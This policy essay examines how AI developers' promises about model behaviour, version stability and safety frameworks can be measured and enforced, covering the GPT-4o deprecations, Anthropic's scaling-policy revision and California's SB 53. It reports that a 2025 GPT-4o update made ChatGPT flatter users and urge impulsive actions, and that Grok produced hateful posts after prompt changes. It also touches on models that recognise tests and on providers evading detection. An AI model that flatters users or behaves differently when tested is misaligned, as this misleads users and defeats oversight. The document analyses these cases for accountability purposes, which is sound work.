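Even excellent adherence leaves many failures at the scale of a popular chatbot. Suppose a model follows a rule in 99.9% of the conversations where the rule matters, and it has 10 million such conversations a day. The number of daily breaches is

10,000,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 10,000,

or about one every nine seconds.

A developer that promised "our model will never break this rule" would therefore break its promise almost immediately. To have a 99% chance of no breaches in a year of 3.65 billion conversations, the model could fail no more than about once in 365 billion conversations. No practical amount of testing could establish such a rate in advance. The promise also would not help anyone distinguish good developers from bad ones, since a competitor with 90% adherence and a million breaches a day would have broken the same promise.

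A developer could still offer a warranty on an imperfect model if it could afford to pay for the failures. At $50 per breach, 10,000 breaches a day would cost $500,000, or about $180 million a year, and improving adherence from 99.9% to 99.99% would save nine-tenths of that. Such a warranty would reward improvement, but only for breaches that users notice and report, which would exclude subtle manipulation.

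A promise about the failure rate is easier to keep and to check. The developer could promise that no more than 1 in 1,000 relevant conversations will break the rule in any quarter, as measured on a random sample of 100,000. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, the sample would contain about 100 breaches, give or take roughly 10 by chance. A count of 130 would be strong evidence that the developer had exceeded the limit.

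Measurement errors can make a developer look worse than it is. Suppose an automated grader catches every real breach but also wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable conversations. It would then raise about 500 false alarms alongside the 100 real breaches, and the developer would appear to be failing at six times the permitted rate. People would have to check the 600 flagged conversations by hand, which is manageable. The contract would also need to specify who picks the sample and who does the checking, because a developer that does both could skew the result in its own favor.

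Promises about testing and correction avoid most of these statistical problems. A developer can promise to run a named test before every release and publish the result, whatever it is. It can also promise to investigate a confirmed breach within two days and report publicly within thirty. The company's employees do this work, so a missed deadline is a breach that nobody can blame on the unpredictability of training.

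Promises about average rates do less for the individual. A patient who receives the one dangerous answer in 1,000 suffers the full harm, even though the developer may have kept its promise. Rates also don't show severity, since 10,000 encouragements to self-harm a day would be far worse than 10,000 clumsy sentences. A developer would need much stricter limits for some rules than for others, and injured people would still need negligence law or something like it.

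### Chan's proposals for reporting

Outsiders currently have little evidence for checking whether developers keep their commitments. Chan distinguishes evidence about how models behave from evidence about developers' processes, and finds gaps in both. Users may not recognize that a model has manipulated them. Evaluations can miss problems that arise only in extremely long chats, and models that can tell when they are being tested are harder to evaluate. Some rules have no clear test. For example, the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, covers data destruction but includes no clear evaluation of whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

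Chan proposes that developers report on every behavior in their specs. Before release, they would use the system card to give test results for each behavior or explain why there are none. After release, they would publish further results at regular intervals or on a live dashboard, and describe how they measured them. They would also keep a public collection of significant violations, to help readers tell an isolated failure from a pattern. Each entry would describe what happened, how serious it was, how the developer investigated, what it fixed, and whether it changed its procedures to prevent a recurrence.

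On the process side, developers would describe what they do to make models follow the spec. They could state a target level of adherence, name an employee responsible for it, and say whether staff may blow the whistle on egregious violations. They could also publish the system prompt and use hardware-signed attestation, in which the computer running the model provides cryptographic proof of what it is running. Outsiders could then verify that the prompt in use matches the published one, though this might reduce performance. Only insiders can currently see a breach of OpenAI's commitment about system messages, but with attestation anybody could look for one.

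Customers could compare these reports when choosing a model, and Chan hopes that developers would compete on them. A gap between a developer's announced process and the one it carried out would also be informative, although plans in a fast-moving field often change for good reasons. But Chan acknowledges that outsiders might not be able to verify the reports, and that the numbers could be hard to interpret. For example, 95% adherence may reflect a lazy developer or a difficult rule.

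Reporting might make the specs themselves worse, which would be its most troubling effect. A developer under pressure to show high adherence could make its rules vaguer, or leave out the ones it expects its models to break. For example, it could replace "Never state a dose without checking the patient's recorded allergies," which a model can easily break, with "Take appropriate care with medical information," which is almost impossible to break. The hospital would learn almost nothing from the second rule. Published scores would add to any similar pressure from the courts.

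Chan replies that developers might keep working on the difficult behaviors privately and announce them once they succeed. The work would continue, but the public would learn of it later, and customers most need to know about the behaviors that do not yet work. A better safeguard would be to measure vagueness as well. OpenAI considers a rule substantive if a reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader will recognize as clearly following or breaking the rule. An auditor could give 100 prompts and answers to pairs of readers and count how often they disagree about whether an answer follows the rule. If they disagreed on 40, the developer would deserve little credit for 99% adherence to that rule.

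There is no good evidence yet that specs are getting vaguer for this reason. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision dropped most of OpenAI's detailed guidance on style, but KIberblick explains the change as letting style follow users' preferences. Mowshowitz makes a more relevant complaint about the revision, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach anyone what to do in hard cases. A model can score well on easy examples without the public learning where the boundaries are.

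### Specs in the hands of regulators and buyers

Publishing a spec doesn't give anyone in particular the right to demand that the developer follow it. But according to Chan, developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models must at least submit their specs to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. This requirement is in Measure 7.1 of the code's safety and security chapter.

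Chan thinks signatories could have to document their adherence to a spec as well as submit it, but only for behaviors connected with the systemic risks that the code covers. A rule against deceiving users is connected with one of those risks, harmful manipulation, so the developer would have to tell the AI Office about its risk thresholds, evaluations, precautions and serious incidents. A rule that the model should obey the law probably falls outside the duty, because failure to follow the law is not on the code's list. The duty probably wouldn't help a hospital worried about patient summaries that leave out allergies either.

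A buyer with enough bargaining power can go further. Chan describes a US executive order requiring AI models bought by the federal government to be truthful when users ask for facts and transparent about ideological judgments. Guidance for agencies suggests asking vendors what they have done that affects factual accuracy. The order covers only those two subjects, but a purchase contract can settle several questions that a published spec leaves open, since it identifies who can complain and can provide a remedy. The hospital could likewise attach a dated version of the spec to its contract, along with a permitted failure rate for the rules it cares about. Later revisions to the spec on the developer's website would then not change what the developer owed the hospital.

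In Interconnects' *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued for requiring developers to publish specs. Only OpenAI had one at the time, and he expected Anthropic and then others to follow. Anthropic did, although Chan later counted only those two developers as having specs. Lambert thought most harm from AI comes from how people use it, so regulators should look at the stage of training that prepares a model for its users rather than the model's size. A spec suits that purpose because people without technical training can read it and it reveals little about a developer's data or other trade secrets.

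Lambert's main argument is that when someone misuses a model, a spec helps show whether they tricked it into doing what its developer tried to prevent or exploited something the developer trained it to do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had similarly said the Model Spec was meant to make clear when something is "a bug vs. a decision". Lambert thought it would be reasonable to hold the developer more liable if harm often came from intended behavior. He wanted disclosure and audits to come first, without any special liability for what companies write in their specs.

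The distinction is useful but gives developers an easy excuse. Given its four reasons for falling short, OpenAI could describe almost any harmful output as unintended, and it would often be right. A regulator who relied on Lambert's categories would also need the record of violations that Chan proposes, because a developer that has known about a harmful behavior for a year and done nothing about it can no longer plausibly call it a bug.

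## Guarantees that a model version will not change

A hospital can attach a dated specification to its contract and still be using a different model next month. If it wants the version it tested to stay the same, it needs a separate commitment from the developer. OpenAI's treatment of its model GPT-4o is the best-documented test of such commitments.

### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. ChatGPT users got whatever version OpenAI was running under that name, and within a year OpenAI had released five major updates. Businesses that used the model through the API, the interface for other companies' software, could instead choose a dated snapshot.

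An April 2025 update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day, and by Sunday the company could see the problem. It edited the system prompt late that night, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and the users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it.

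OpenAI then promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, even when user ratings looked good. Outsiders can check only the first promise. OpenAI publishes running release notes for ChatGPT, but its *Changelog* for API customers is less informative about `chat-latest`, a name that always points to a recent ChatGPT model. In the entries for August, October and November 2026, OpenAI announces a new version without describing how its behavior differs, and links to another page for details.

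When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day and moved existing conversations to the new model. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Many users objected, some because they relied on GPT-4o for creative work or emotional nuance. Within a day Sam Altman said that paying users would get GPT-4o back, and on August 12 he added, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." According to *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, called it "my commitment" that users would get a heads-up, "just like we do in the API".

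OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models now had the warmth users had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Even if ChatGPT had only 100 million daily users, 0.1% would be 100,000 people. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs, their own configured versions of ChatGPT, until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

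OpenAI therefore kept its promise to restore the model, and it gave 15 days' notice. Whether that is "plenty" is arguable, because Altman never said how long the notice would be. Turley's comparison with the API is easier to check.

| Version of GPT-4o | Notice | End of access | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal | None | August 7, 2025 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, final removal | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 |
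| API, `chatgpt-4o-latest` | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 |
| API, May 2024 snapshot | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 |
| API, August and November 2024 snapshots | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 (planned) | 92 |

The last row is the most serious discrepancy. By August 2026, OpenAI had promised on its *Deprecations* page to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns required a faster timeline. Two months later, it gave users of the last GPT-4o snapshots only three months' notice. Digital Matters, a small trade site, points out in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) that OpenAI's notice gives no reason. OpenAI may have a safety reason, but it has not cited one. A user of its developer forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

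A business that had built a product on GPT-4o would have a better claim of promissory estoppel than Oliver Smith had against Substack. Six months is a definite period, and the business could show what it had spent in reliance on it. It would still have to overcome any terms in its contract that let OpenAI change the service.

### What a dated snapshot fixes

A snapshot fixes the weights. If OpenAI trains a better version, it gives that version a new name, and software that calls the old name keeps using the old weights. The output can still vary from one request to the next, because models usually choose their words partly at random. But the probability of each possible output should stay the same as long as nothing else changes.

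Even if a model version stays fixed, much else in the service can change. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. The models kept their names, but OpenAI advised customers to rerun their tests because results on visual tasks would differ. When it released GPT-6 Astra that month, OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a conversation for review, so a task might fail even though the model would have completed it.

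Tools add more variation. In November OpenAI began offering healthcare configurations that let a model search a dedicated index of medical sources. A hospital using one could get a different answer from one day to the next because the index had changed. To restore last month's behavior, the hospital would need a record of the system prompt, filters, search index and serving software, as well as the snapshot's name.

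Some model names do not refer to a fixed version. According to Google's Gemini API changelog, `gemini-flash-latest` pointed to one model after January 21, 2026, and to another after May 19. This is harmless if customers understand it, and the word "latest" gives them fair warning.

### Retirement terms

Even a snapshot that never changes is available only as long as the developer keeps it running. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to how many there are, so it retires old ones to make room. The companies' published terms differ considerably.

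| Developer | Notice before retirement | Minimum life | Requests to the old name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 for specialized and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | None stated | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | A "not sooner than" date, usually a year after release | Fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | Varies: 103 days for Gemini 2.0 Flash, none in the changelog for Gemini 3.7 Flash | None stated in the changelog | May go to a newer model |

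When a request fails, the customer at least learns that the model is gone. Google sometimes substitutes a newer model instead. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on August 13, 2026, and on October 8 its changelog recorded that requests for that model now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A hospital that had spent those eight weeks testing Gemini 3.7 Flash could have kept requesting it by name, but the answers would have come from a model the hospital had never tested. On Google Cloud, by contrast, Google says that a request for a retired model typically returns an error.

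Google's assurance about its Gemini 2.5 models was also short-lived. On September 18, it said that the models were not deprecated and that it would serve them "until further notice". By late November, oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list of retirement dates, showed that from December 1 requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash would go to another model and be billed at the other model's price. "Until further notice" let Google decide the timing, so the change did not break its assurance.

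Developers can also rewrite the notice terms. In the autumn of 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page offered at least six months' notice and a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. The page now offers 60 days' notice and lists "not sooner than" dates under the heading "Tentative retirement date". Users of Claude Opus 3 got about six months' notice in 2025, but users of Claude Opus 4.5 will get exactly 60 days before it retires on January 22, 2027. OpenAI made a smaller change sometime after August 2026, adding image models to the category that gets only three months' notice. Users of one image model got six months' notice in June, while users of its successor got three in November. OpenAI has also moved announced dates. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought forward the deadline for customers to start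 new fine-tuning jobs, which train a model further on their own data, from January 6 to December 15.

The contracts for these services have given the companies more freedom than the notice pages suggest. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms let it discontinue the service if it gave advance notice and refunded unused payments, while Anthropic's consumer terms let it modify or discontinue its service without notice. Google Cloud's general terms promised 12 months' notice before Google discontinued a service, unless Google replaced it with something materially similar. Google applies that clause only to listed services. If Google replaced a listed model, a customer might dispute that the successor was materially similar, for example because it summarized records differently.

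Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, even after retirement, and hopes to make past models available again someday. It has kept Claude Opus 3 available after retirement, a model it chose partly because so many users loved it. Preserving weights makes it possible to restore a model later or study it after an accident, but a hospital that relies on the model can't run it in the meantime. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running past its shutdown date. A customer that needs certainty should negotiate this before building on a model, while it can still choose a competitor.

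### Grok's altered instructions

A chatbot's behavior can change substantially without retraining. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had modified Grok's prompt without authorization early that morning to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company then published Grok's system prompts, promised that employees could no longer change them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

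In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments. Chan attributes the comments to an unauthorized prompt change, but xAI gave that explanation for the May incident. xAI said the July posts happened because an update to software upstream of the bot restored old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

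To its users, Grok was the same product throughout. A guarantee covering only the weights would have been true on each of those days. A promise to review prompt edits might not have helped in July either, if nobody thought to treat a software update as an edit. Chan found no measures against unauthorized prompt changes in the risk management framework that xAI published that August.

Businesses that use the API can protect themselves better than the public can, because they usually write their own system prompts and can keep copies of them. Patients who use a hospital's chatbot depend on the hospital to keep copies.

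### Detecting silent changes

Customers can look for changes by sampling a model's answers at two different times and comparing them. Suppose a hospital finds a question to which its snapshot answers "yes" half the time. It asks the question 400 times in January and 400 times in February, and the share of "yes" answers rises from 50% to 60%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.035,

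so the ten-point rise is nearly three standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. The hospital shouldn't use too loose a threshold, however. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a more general version in *Model Equality Testing* (2025). They collected answers to many prompts from a company's API and from a reference copy of the model, then measured how much the two sets of text differed. With about ten answers per prompt, their test typically caught alterations such as compressed weights around 77% of the time. They tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models and found that 11 produced different output from the weights Meta had released. Closed models have no public reference copy, so a customer has to save answers from the day it first tested the model.

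In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues described a method that can detect a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Before a model produces a token (a word or part of one), it assigns a probability to each candidate, and some APIs report the logarithms of these probabilities. The researchers requested one token at a time and compared the average log probabilities before and after a suspected change. Their method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) doesn't need reported probabilities. They looked for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable, so that a slight change to the model switches its answer from one to the other.

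Developers are making both methods harder to use. GPT-6 Astra does not report log probabilities or let customers set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The method based on near-ties works best at low temperatures. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its API in October 2026, and Google deprecated its own in July. The companies may have had ordinary engineering reasons for this, but a developer that wanted customers to trust its snapshots could keep such a setting for auditors.

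A dishonest provider can also evade detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on text work poorly when a provider substitutes a cheaper model for a random fraction of requests, or recognizes the test questions and answers them with the real model. Even a successful test shows only that something changed. It would have flagged the repair of GPT-6 Sol's image processing as readily as a secret downgrade, and the customer would have had to ask OpenAI which had occurred.

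### Attestation

Hardware-signed attestation can answer the question more directly. It works roughly as follows.

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes the means to check signatures made with it.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software, the weights and the system prompt. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the input changes.
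3. The customer sends a random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old reply.
4. The chip signs the hash together with the random number.
5. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in its contract.

The developer does not have to reveal the weights, since the fingerprint is enough to show that they have not changed. Chan suggests that developers use their safety frameworks to announce any plan to adopt attestation, because a developer may accept the burden only if it knows that others will too.

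Attestation shows what is running but not how it behaves, and it covers only what the designers included in the hash. If xAI had attested only Grok's weights, the check would not have caught either incident. The customer also has to trust the chip. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract its signing keys with equipment costing less than $1,000, and then forge attestations. The developer, or the cloud company it rents from, has that access, so attestation protects better against a careless or rogue employee than against a company determined to cheat.

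### Plans approved in advance and liability afterwards

American regulators already let some medical AI change after approval. A maker normally needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly changes a medical device. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again.

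In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks makers of AI devices to describe each planned change, provide a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. Suppose the hospital's record summarizer counted as a medical device, though many administrative tools do not. Its maker might plan to retrain it on new record formats and commit to releasing a retrained version only if it omits an allergy in no more than 2 of 1,000 test records. If the maker also wanted the software to recommend doses, it would need a new authorization, because a plan cannot extend the device's intended use.

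The maker cannot loosen that limit on its own, because changing the plan generally requires the FDA's approval. The notice terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lack this protection. However, the method suits a device with one measurable function, and nobody could list in advance every way a general chatbot might change.

European law addresses changes to a product by imposing liability after they cause harm. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it counts software as a product even when customers use it over the internet. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, classed a general assistant as a service. Under the older European rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The new directive removes that defense if the defect comes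 from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Until then, the older rules apply. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the directive would not cover it. But the directive's recitals treat a substantially modified product as new from the date of the modification, so an update like the one in April 2025 could bring an old chatbot under the directive if a court considered the change substantial.

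The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The hospital could not use it to recover the cost of retesting a changed model. Developers could also argue that a wrong answer is mere information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. A claimant would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer.

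### Versions and behavior

As the liability for missing updates shows, a frozen model keeps its faults. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and a promise to keep the model unchanged would have preserved that weakness. Some users who wanted GPT-4o back valued the same warmth that could make it dangerous to others. Bereaved families have since sued OpenAI over conversations with it.

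Some promises make sense only for a particular version of a model. The developer can promise to always use the same weights under a given model name, log every change to the surrounding system, run the version until a stated date, and reject requests after that date instead of sending them to a substitute.

The properties patients care about should hold across versions. Patients care a lot about whether a summary of their records mentions their allergies, but not about which weights produced it. The developer or the hospital could promise them that no replacement will omit allergies more often than the version before it. This lets the developer keep improving the model, and the promise still applies after a snapshot is retired.

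The length of notice matters because checking such a promise takes time. Suppose the old version omits an allergy in 2 of 1,000 records, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing if the new one does so in 4. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about 9,000 records from each version. If a nurse takes two minutes to check each summary, checking both sets takes 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. One nurse could finish within OpenAI's six months, but not within its three months for GPT-4o. Anthropic's 60 days would require two nurses.

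A sensible guarantee would let the developer make urgent safety repairs immediately, provided that it tells customers within a day what it changed and which fault it was fixing. When OpenAI saw that its April 2025 update had made the model flatter users, it rewrote the system prompt on a Sunday night. A contract that forbade any change without 60 days' notice would have kept users on the flattering version into the summer. The developer should also keep the earlier version available for testing, so that customers can see what else the repair altered.

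## From voluntary pledges to California's SB 53

A promise to keep a model version running protects the customers who use it. Developers have also promised to test dangerous models, guard them against theft and withhold some of them from release, mostly to protect people who are not customers. At first nobody could enforce these promises, but California now can, though the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

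### Eight pledges to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included searching their models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what their models could and could not do. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and no procedure for checking whether companies kept them.

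Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what the 16 companies had done. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, they split the commitment on weights into three questions: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a program to detect insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

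The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this measure, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to reveal their security measures to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues add that the commitment on model weights makes little sense for companies that largely don't develop models. The high scores are also uncertain, because they rely on the companies' own accounts and may reflect things the companies would have done anyway.

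The wording also limited what companies had to do. The first seven companies' promises covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the later companies' promises covered only models more powerful than their own best. One sentence commits companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", a promise that is almost impossible to break. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had fulfilled them, and suggest that each company publish a report after six months.

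### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, two months after signing, Anthropic published a much more specific promise of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy was a safety framework, which is a developer's plan for testing models for severe risks and responding when tests find them. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build models faster than it could make them safe. The May 2025 edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), set out the procedure for doing so.

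1. Anthropic tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. If it cannot show that the model is below the threshold, it acts as though the model has crossed it.
2. A model above the threshold needs stronger safeguards against misuse, theft or both.
3. If Anthropic cannot put these in place immediately, it may use quicker measures that give the same level of assurance.
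4. If those fail too, it withdraws the model or, where the danger is theft, deletes the weights. It also pauses training of equally capable models until its security is good enough.

Two footnotes weakened this promise. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, although it would then admit the danger and press the US government to regulate. If the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

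Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Withdraw the model or pause training | No general duty to pause |
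| Competitors | May lower safeguards if a rival has crossed a threshold without them | Delays if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all rivals near the frontier have strong safety measures |
| Future safeguards | Requirements tied to thresholds | Public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |
| Reporting | Summaries when it releases a model | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

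Outsiders can check some of the promises in the new version more easily than those in the old one. A missed risk report is obvious, whereas under the old version only Anthropic could really judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. But the table's second row covers only models able to compress two years of past AI progress into one, and Anthropic judges whether the conditions hold. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, had proposed a stricter form of conditional promise, in which a developer also explains how its rivals could give it the assurance it needs.

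Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, led the revision at Anthropic and defended it. He argued that a company cannot know far in advance which promises will still make sense, and that pausing while careless rivals continued might make the world less safe. Anthropic (2026) gave two more reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It also doubted that any company could meet the security standards for later thresholds by itself.

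Karnofsky's most interesting reason for dropping the promise is that it put pressure on Anthropic's own judgment. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes him as describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting otherwise could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. This is a good argument against letting a company judge when its own promise applies, but it supports having an outsider judge at least as well as it supports dropping the promise.

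Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as recalling that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka still thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before a threshold forced it to. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

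In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that people had made career decisions relying on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what or who had relied on it. The judge in Oliver Smith's case against Substack asked for much the same evidence.

Anthropic's critics have the stronger moral argument. Its employees knew that people wanted assurance and gave it to them, which is most of what Scanlon's principle requires. As a legal promise, however, the old policy was weak from the start, because Anthropic could release itself without anyone else's consent, and it did. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that, before version 3.0, a spokesperson denied that the company could update the policy at any time and pointed to the approval process, which required a vote by Anthropic's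 own board and consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board. By July 8, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the company paused some training and evaluation in the summer of 2026, when a model called Astra approached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework listed no safeguards for models at that level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached it. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it would adopt new safeguards, update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

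Pausing work on a new model is expensive, so it is better evidence of good faith than anything a company writes in a framework. But OpenAI had just had a serious incident with its models, and it had reputational reasons to be careful. Outsiders also cannot tell from one decision whether OpenAI would hold back a model if a rival were about to overtake it. Assurance matters most in that situation, and the prospect of being overtaken led Anthropic to withdraw its promise.

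### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes a developer's safety framework enforceable. The statute (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

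Such a developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models it uses internally. The statute does not set the thresholds or specify the safeguards. A developer could apparently cover outside evaluators by explaining that it seldom uses them.

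The developer must review its framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 would therefore also have allowed Anthropic to drop a promise to pause, as long as it gave its reasons in time.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An analysis by the California Assembly lists this exception among the amendments that softened the bill.

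All of this applies only to "catastrophic" risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A hospital whose model leaves allergies out of patient records would have to rely on other protections, such as its contract or consumer protection law.

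Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation was and cannot exceed $1 million. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis.

### The price of a violation

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money when the size of the penalty times the chance of receiving it exceeds the gain from the breach. At the maximum penalty of $1 million, even certain punishment deters only breaches worth less than $1 million. If the chance of a penalty is 10%, the limit falls to $100,000.

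If releasing a model before its promised safeguards are ready would save a developer $10 million, as much as secretly replacing the hospital's snapshot, and the chance of being caught is again 10%, the penalty must exceed $100 million to deter it. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. To exceed $100 million, the attorney general would have to prove more than 100 separate violations, and the statute does not explain how to count them. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, notes that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes.

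Almost all the deterrence therefore has to come from elsewhere. If a public finding against the developer would also cost it $100 million in lost business, the threat of a lawsuit would be enough to deter it. SB 53 also makes violations more likely to be detected. The law bars developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a violation to the attorney general, and large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

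New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The California and New York laws have no such requirement. Audits raise the chance of a penalty, *p*, but not the fine, *F*. If they increased that chance from 10% to 90%, a $1 million fine would deter breaches worth up to $900,000, which is still very little to a large developer.

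### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

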